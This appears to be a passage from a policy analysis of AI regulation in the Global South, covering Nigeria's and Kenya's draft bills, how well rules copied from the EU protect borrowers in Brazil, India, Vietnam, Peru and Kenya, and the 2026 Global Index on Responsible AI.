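The researchers counted 136 provisions on evaluation, but only six were in binding law. Ninety allowed or required organisations to assess themselves, and most named a kind of test without defining a passing result. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but their detailed findings include one exception, Article 30 of Korea's AI law. None of the seven Global South countries has such a duty in force.

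Brazil's 18 binding provisions come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules, so they don't contradict this. The rules on courts' use of AI, for example, require a court to report a harmful incident involving generative AI within 72 hours. This duty is backed by corrective action, but it binds the courts and not the company that trained the model.

The 22 percent figure is a poor measure of how well any one country protects people. Schwab and colleagues counted only provisions aimed at general-purpose AI, so a strong rule on credit scoring would mostly fall outside the survey. They also took their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete. They recorded what texts require, but some guidance has an effect even though it isn't binding. A Chilean expert told them that chatbots on commercial websites in Chile now identify themselves as AI after the consumer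 agency recommended it without requiring it.

The survey's evidence on institutions is more convincing. Eleven jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what its evaluations find. Creating such a body is easier than giving it power over a foreign company, and withholding that power also avoids a dispute with the US government.

### Nigeria's strong draft

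Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the survey. A Senate committee has advised against Kenya's bill. Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill is much wider and also covers electronic contracts and public records. It followed a series of narrower proposals. Okolo and Raji note that one of these, from 2023, called for risk assessment but didn't sort risks into levels.

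Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* describes extensive powers for the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which could audit companies, accredit independent AI auditors, order corrections and suspend a system that posed an imminent risk. Fines could reach ₦10 million (about $7,300) or 2 percent of a company's annual revenue in Nigeria, depending on how serious the breach was. AI systems would have to be fair, transparent, secure, non-discriminatory and open to human oversight.

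If a lender in Lagos used a scoring model that marked down certain neighbourhoods, Nigeria's bill would bind the lender as a deployer, and NITDA could audit the model. But like Kenya's bill, it leaves the classification of risks to later regulations, which would have to consider factors such as the severity and reversibility of the harm. WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) reports that high-stakes systems in finance would need an annual impact assessment. That would be a strong duty once NITDA had written the regulations.

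The fine is better designed than Kenya's flat maximum because it can rise with a company's size. Two percent of revenue exceeds ₦10 million once a lender earns more than ₦500 million (about $370,000) a year in Nigeria. But a frontier developer that earned $20 million a year from Nigerian customers would pay at most $400,000, which wouldn't persuade it to retrain a model it sells worldwide. NITDA's power to suspend a system matters more in that case, provided the agency can find out what the model does.

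The bill has other gaps. Schwab and colleagues found no outright prohibitions in it concerning general-purpose AI, and no duty to report serious incidents. A developer might therefore have to show an auditor its risk procedures but have no duty to tell anyone when a model caused serious harm.

A separate Nigerian bill would require more of foreign companies. According to Adaramola, they would have to store Nigerian users' data in the country and, if they trained models on Nigerian data, pay 2 percent of their Nigerian revenue into an AI fund. At least 30 percent of their research using such data would have to take place in Nigeria. Penalties would range from 10 percent of Nigerian turnover to ₦1 billion. These rules draw little from EU or US law and respond to a real grievance about who profits from Nigerian data. They would do little to make a model safer, yet a company could pay a far larger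 penalty for breaking them than for deploying a dangerous system.

None of this is known to be in force, and the main bill's strict wording doesn't require anyone to test anything until it passes. In January, WeeTracker expected the bill to become law by March. In July, ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) gave another optimistic forecast, but at the end of the month Schwab and colleagues still classed the bill as a proposal in committee.

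### Does safety travel inside the model?

Countries without frontier developers might benefit from foreign rules without copying them. If the EU's code leads a developer to train a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, people in Lagos and Lima normally get the same model. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda makes a similar argument. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a different version for each market is expensive, so the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it.

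Christoph (2026) doubts that AI rules will spread as the EU's data protection law did. Companies found it cheaper to run one system for personal data than two, but they can sell the same AI model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. European customers might get full risk assessments while customers in Nigeria get only what Nigerian law requires. Leaving out the other documents costs a company little, because it has already paid to train the model.

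The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where European rules may eventually require changes to the model itself, and thinks the EU could influence developers' practice there if it specifies its requirements early enough. Iradukunda's claim covers only the signatories. Both arguments are therefore consistent with a model's safety training reaching other countries while its documentation does not. A bank in Lagos that builds a loan assistant on a foreign model needs that documentation to find out whether the model suits Nigerian borrowers. A local rule requiring vendors to hand it over could give the bank access that European law doesn't.

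A developer's safeguards may not protect every country equally. Developers also protect users with filters and monitoring that run outside the model, and they can set these differently for each country. Safety training can work unevenly across languages if a developer tests refusals mainly in English. Protection that depends on foreign rules can also be lost when those rules change. If the EU weakened its code or Congress overrode SB 53, a developer could relax its safeguards in Nigeria, and Nigerian legislators would have no say.

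Nobody seems to have measured how much of the protection reaches other markets. A university in Lagos could start by sending one model the same dangerous requests in English, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, from accounts in Nigeria and in Europe. If the Nigerian and European accounts got different answers, that would support Christoph's view that companies can offer each market different terms. Answers that varied with the language would show that even a safeguard built into the model may protect some people less than others.

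## When copied rules keep their safety function

If a bank unfairly refuses someone a loan because of its scoring software, their chances of doing anything about it depend on which of the five links their country has. In the table, a link is "present" if binding rules supply it, "delegated" if a law leaves it to the government or a regulator, "proposed" if it exists only in a bill, and "absent" if it isn't even in a bill. A duty counts only if it concerns the software itself, such as a duty to manage its risks or document how it works. India's row covers its banking rules, because its Guidelines leave AI to existing regulators.

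| | Trigger | Duty | Bound party | Checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (Senate bill) | Proposed, but delegated to regulators | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| India (banking rules) | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Vietnam (law in force) | Present since August 2026, delegated before | Present | Present | Present | Delegated, with fines still unclear |
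| Peru (law and regulation) | Present | Present | Present | Present but weak | Absent |
| Kenya (bill, rejected in committee) | Proposed, but delegated to a minister | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |

India has no AI law, but it has nearly the full chain for lending. It lacks a duty to test credit-scoring models for unfair patterns, which the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) could probably impose with one instruction. Brazil needs a vote in Congress and then a decision by its Central Bank.

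The table makes Vietnam and Peru look somewhat better than they are. A Vietnamese bank can avoid the trigger by having an officer approve each loan, and neither country clearly requires lenders to compare refusal rates between groups. Of the five, only Brazil's bill would clearly require a lender to check for discriminatory results.

The ranking also depends on the type of harm. From September 2027, a job applicant wrongly rejected by recruitment software will have more legal protection in Peru than in India or Vietnam.

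### How the rules fail

Peru's regulation lacks force against lenders because it sets no penalty of its own for violations, and ministers can't add one without Congress. *The Rise of AI Authorities?* (Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto, 2026) describes a Peruvian bill, pending when the paper was written, that would let the supervising secretariat audit AI systems and prohibit those that break the law.

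Vietnam's high-risk duties were suspended until the Prime Minister's list took effect. This fault was much easier to repair, because one decision was enough to bring the duties into force. Kenya's bill would also have suspended its duties until a list was issued, with no deadline for issuing it, and Brazil's could leave the duties on lending suspended for as long as the Central Bank chose. A legislature can easily guard against this by writing a short default list into the law, to apply until the government issues its own.

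Distortion is harder to repair because the government gains from it. Vietnam's ban on fake content and India's three-hour removal deadline could both be used against critics, though nobody has yet documented a prosecution of a critic under Vietnam's AI law. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a report by an American think tank that opposes copying the EU, gives an example from platform regulation in Nigeria. A 2022 Nigerian code borrowed the idea of heavier duties for large platforms from the EU's Digital Services Act. It also gave platforms 48 hours to remove unlawful content and let a government agency demand the identity of whoever posted it.

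Some faulty rules never reach the public. Kenya's Senate committee advised against its bill, and India's ministry dropped its permit rule after two weeks. But legislators can also remove protections. Brazilian senators deleted a power over "information integrity" that a government could have abused, but they also dropped the entry on credit scoring. South Africa's minister withdrew a draft because of its invented references, not its design, so the withdrawal hardly shows that review catches faulty rules.

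A single law can combine sound rules with several of these faults. In Vietnam's law, the rules on railway signals look sound, but the penalties for banks are unfinished and the rules on fake content threaten free speech. Calling the whole law a success or a failure would hide most of what a drafter elsewhere needs to know.

### Testing the explanations

Weak state capacity is the usual explanation for why copied laws fail, and it explains some of these failures. Brazil's data protection authority did little until it had more staff and autonomy. But capacity doesn't explain Peru's case well, because a legislature doesn't need engineers to write a fine into a statute.

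Kenya fits even less well. ITIF reports that Kenya's data protection office had a resource gap of 76 percent under its 2022–2025 plan. The office still resolved thousands of complaints and ordered companies to pay compensation. Deasey-Weinstein points out in *When the framework doesn't fit* that the EU fell behind schedule on the AI Act despite allocating roughly €1 billion to implementing and enforcing it. Capacity seems to affect how well a regulator does its work more than it affects whether legislators give it the powers it needs.

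A second explanation is that borrowed laws work when the borrowing country adapts them. The study of transplanted legal systems supports this, and so do Kenya's compensation orders. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) argues more generally that different rules can do the same job, based on 327 policy documents from four international forums, including the African Union and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. To limit bias, for example, the EU relies on legal compliance, while ASEAN relies on voluntary standards and notices to users.

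The documents are good evidence that these forums share aims, but not that a voluntary standard catches as many unfair models as a legal duty does. Two of the five countries also show how adaptation can weaken a rule. Vietnam added an exception for loans that an officer approves, and Brazil dropped the entry on credit scoring. Adaptation protects people only when it makes help easier to get or makes them harder for a company to ignore.

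The best-supported explanation is that a rule works when a regulator already has power over the companies it covers. The Reserve Bank of India provides most of the protection that Indian borrowers have. In Nigeria, the competition and consumer commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 for breaking data protection rules, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025). Fines under Nigeria's AI bill would probably never reach that amount.

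Even so, a regulator may leave its powers unused. Vietnam's central bank was still drafting its AI rules in August. Brazil's data protection law already lets the authority audit automated decisions for discrimination, as Saverino and colleagues note, but the authority's best-known cases have been about iris scans and data sharing. The regulator needs a specific instruction to look for unfair models, and preferably a duty to publish what it finds.

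Political purpose helps explain which parts of a law a government finishes first. India wrote binding rules on deepfakes within months and has none on unfair hiring software. Inferring the purpose from the result would be circular, so a fair test has to identify in advance who would gain from enforcement. Peru doesn't fit the explanation well. Its regulation lists lending and hiring as high-risk but gives officials little new power over speech, and a self-interested government should want the opposite. Kenya's compensation orders don't obviously benefit ministers either.

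Market size matters mainly for foreign developers, since a local bank can't easily leave the country. It isn't decisive even for foreign companies. India has the largest market of the five and still dropped its permit rule after companies objected. Kenya's market is far smaller, yet in September 2024 its courts allowed former Facebook moderators to pursue a $1.6 billion lawsuit under Kenyan labour law. The moderators worked in Kenya, which probably mattered more than how many Kenyans use Facebook.

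Independent courts are the best protection against distortion. Kenya's High Court struck down vaguely worded speech offences, and Vietnam has no comparable check. Courts do less about hidden harm, because somebody has to notice it and sue. India's Supreme Court ordered checks on Telangana's ration cards only after the state had cancelled them. Brazil's data protection law had almost no effect for years, even though the country's courts were independent. Vietnam may well keep its trains safe without independent courts, since the government wants them safe anyway.

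Five countries are too few to distinguish between six explanations, because almost any combination of the explanations would fit. The comparison does suggest that different explanations apply to different faults. For example, Peru could add its missing penalty without becoming richer, and hiring more inspectors in Vietnam would not help satirists there.

### Evidence from 135 countries

A larger sample helps with one part of the problem, the shortage of binding rules. For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), local researchers in 135 countries and territories answered up to 382 questions about what governments did between November 2023 and September 2025. Reviewers then checked the answers. Government policy makes up 60 percent of a country's score, wider conditions such as the rule of law 30 percent, and the work of civil society groups 10 percent.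 A country loses up to a tenth of its score if its government has used AI in dangerous ways.

Governments in the Global South covered an average of 4.7 of the index's 17 topics in their AI policies, up from 2.5 in the first edition. But 78 percent of that coverage was non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North. These percentages count each topic in each country separately, so one law that covers ten topics counts ten times. Of the 76 cases in which coverage became enforceable between the two editions, only nine were in the South.

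This last comparison exaggerates the gap. The EU AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 gains, because Adams and colleagues counted it separately for each of the 21 member states in the index. Without those 51, the North still leads by 16 to nine, even though the South has 98 of the 135 countries. Some of the European gains also come from the Act's high-risk duties, which haven't taken effect yet.

Peru's AI regulation shows that rules can be binding in form without being enforced. Adams and colleagues praise it for creating enforceable obligations on 13 topics, more than any other country in the Global South. They also describe impact assessments as mandatory for AI used in employment, but companies may skip them. An index that scores countries on binding texts will still count Peru's duties that carry no fine.

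The evidence on implementation has a similar weakness. Where a country had a policy on a topic, researchers found some sign that the government was carrying it out in 66 percent of cases in the Global North and 45 percent in the Global South. The most common sign was training courses and workshops, which 70 countries had held, while only 28 had an independent oversight body. A ministry can hold a workshop on fairness without asking a bank for its refusal rates, so even the 45 percent figure probably overstates implementation.

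Brazil ranked 11th overall with 63 points out of 100, ahead of Peru with 50, India and Vietnam with about 42 each, and Kenya with 40. Brazil had no general AI law, but the index also gives points for strategies, government programmes and favourable conditions. The ranking does not count Vietnam's AI law, which passed ten weeks after the data ended, or India's Guidelines and Kenya's bill.

### Should countries copy at all?

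ITIF thinks countries in the Global South should reject EU-style rules for AI and data. Its best argument is that compliance costs fall hardest on small local firms, while established foreign firms sell them the tools to comply. In Brazil, the number of Western companies selling privacy technology rose from none to 17 in 2021, compared with four Brazilian companies. Copying EU rules also didn't bring much access to Europe. When ITIF wrote in 2025, India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all adopted laws resembling the GDPR, but none had received the EU decision that lets personal data flow freely.

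Other parts of the case are weaker. ITIF cites a study that found restrictions on data cut South Africa's output by 9.1 percent between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR took effect only in 2018, so laws copied from it can't explain much of that loss. Most of ITIF's other figures measure what the GDPR cost European companies. They are weak evidence about the effects of AI rules in Africa, and they don't measure the harm that such rules might prevent.

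ITIF also describes Peru's 2023 law as closely aligned with the EU approach, though it has only five articles and imposes no duties on companies. ITIF praised India and South Africa for avoiding rules like the AI Act, but India's government has since said it needs a law, and South Africa's withdrawn draft included risk levels taken from the Act. ITIF's advice would suit large American technology companies and relies partly on their own estimates, such as Meta's forecast of what the metaverse could do for Indonesia's economy.

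Others would keep the European structure and strengthen people's rights. Mendes and Kira defend Brazil's bill on these grounds, though Mendes helped draft it. Stronger rights let people act when inspectors don't, and Kenya's compensation orders suggest that they will if claiming is easy. But few borrowers ever learn that a model treated them unfairly, and legislators can narrow the rights late in the process, as Brazil's senators did.

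The Tony Blair Institute also favours adaptation, but in five steps, from defining objectives to continual revision. Its advice on procedure is sensible but gives legislators little help with the hard choices, because it deliberately avoids recommending particular rules. The institute works with leaders in more than 45 countries, so it has an interest in reforms that call for outside advice.

A third group wants working institutions before new laws. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u ask why African states should add more digital laws when they haven't enforced the ones they have. Many have passed data protection laws without setting up or funding a regulator. Yilma and Mutung'u want governments to find out first how companies and public bodies use AI locally and whom it harms. They do think Africa needs AI legislation, but not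 as a way to "signal regulatory modernity".

Deasey-Weinstein, who leads work on AI for the Cayman Islands' digital strategy, recommends equipping existing regulators instead of creating a new one. This is clearly right for a territory of 89,000 people. But the islands also have an experienced financial regulator, which many poorer countries lack, so her advice may be harder to apply in those countries than she hopes. As an official, she has some interest in presenting her government's choice as a model.

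If a country waits for institutions before it legislates, nobody may build them, as with Indonesia's ethics council. A regulator also needs a statute before it can demand a company's records, so a country can't finish building the institution before it writes the law. Saverino and colleagues think Brazil's data protection authority might need a constitutional amendment before it can oversee AI. The authority had objected to a separate AI regulator because their powers would overlap, and it gained the coordinating role as a result. That may be the best arrangement, but the authority had a stake in the decision when it gave its advice.

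Chowdhury and Das recommend starting with two or three sectors. A 2025 law in Uruguay shows how this can work. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery apps. According to Adams and colleagues, workers can demand a written explanation of any automated decision that affects their conditions, including suspension and dismissal. They can also organise and bargain collectively. A union could therefore look for unfair patterns in its members' suspensions. Mexico also requires platforms to explain how customer ratings and other factors affect the work they assign.

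Both laws are recent, and the index records their terms but not their results. Starting with a few sectors also makes everyone else wait, and well-organised groups such as delivery riders, who can strike, are likely to be covered before groups such as rejected job applicants, who don't know one another. Companies may favour sector rules because they prefer a regulator they already know, as business groups did in Brazil. Even so, a narrow law with a definite duty seems a better first step for most countries than a general act whose regulator doesn't exist.

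The last option is to rely on someone else's checks. Iradukunda's proposal to send reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office is one version. ITIF prefers an arrangement among Asia-Pacific economies in which privacy authorities can ask each other for help with enforcement. Authorities from 11 economies take part, including Malaysia, Mexico and the Philippines, and each keeps its own law. This is an efficient use of a small staff when the model comes from a foreign company, since one good investigation can serve several countries.

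The arrangement does nothing about purely local lenders. Participation is voluntary, and the foreign authority decides which requests to pursue. The arrangement also concerns privacy, so its members would have to extend it to test AI models. The countries that do the checking gain influence over other countries' standards, and large companies gain from facing fewer separate investigations. These gains are no reason to refuse help, but a government should keep the power to act alone when its partners aren't interested.

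### Measuring harm that didn't happen

All these positions rest on little evidence about results. Of the five countries, only Vietnam and Peru have general AI laws in force, and their duties on lenders have only just begun to apply. Nobody seems to have published loan refusal rates from before and after either law. A lack of enforcement cases could mean that lenders are following the rules or that nobody is checking.

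Harm by governments is just as hard to count. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 governments had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass facial recognition. The list includes Brazil, India and Kenya, as well as Canada and Germany, but not Vietnam or Peru. They acknowledge that such uses may be easier to detect in open countries, so Vietnam's absence is weak evidence that its government uses AI with restraint.

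Peru's staggered deadlines allow a better test. The regulation's duties have applied to finance since September 2026 but won't apply to commerce until September 2027, so a shop that sells on credit may have a year longer to comply than a bank. Researchers could send banks and shops matched credit applications that differ only in the applicant's neighbourhood, then repeat this after the shops' deadline. If the gap in refusal rates between neighbourhoods narrowed first at the banks and later at the shops, that would be decent evidence that the regulation changes behaviour even without fines. One round of results wouldn't be conclusive, because banks and shops serve different customers and a change in the economy could affect them differently. Researchers would need to start soon, because the first round has to happen before the shops must comply.
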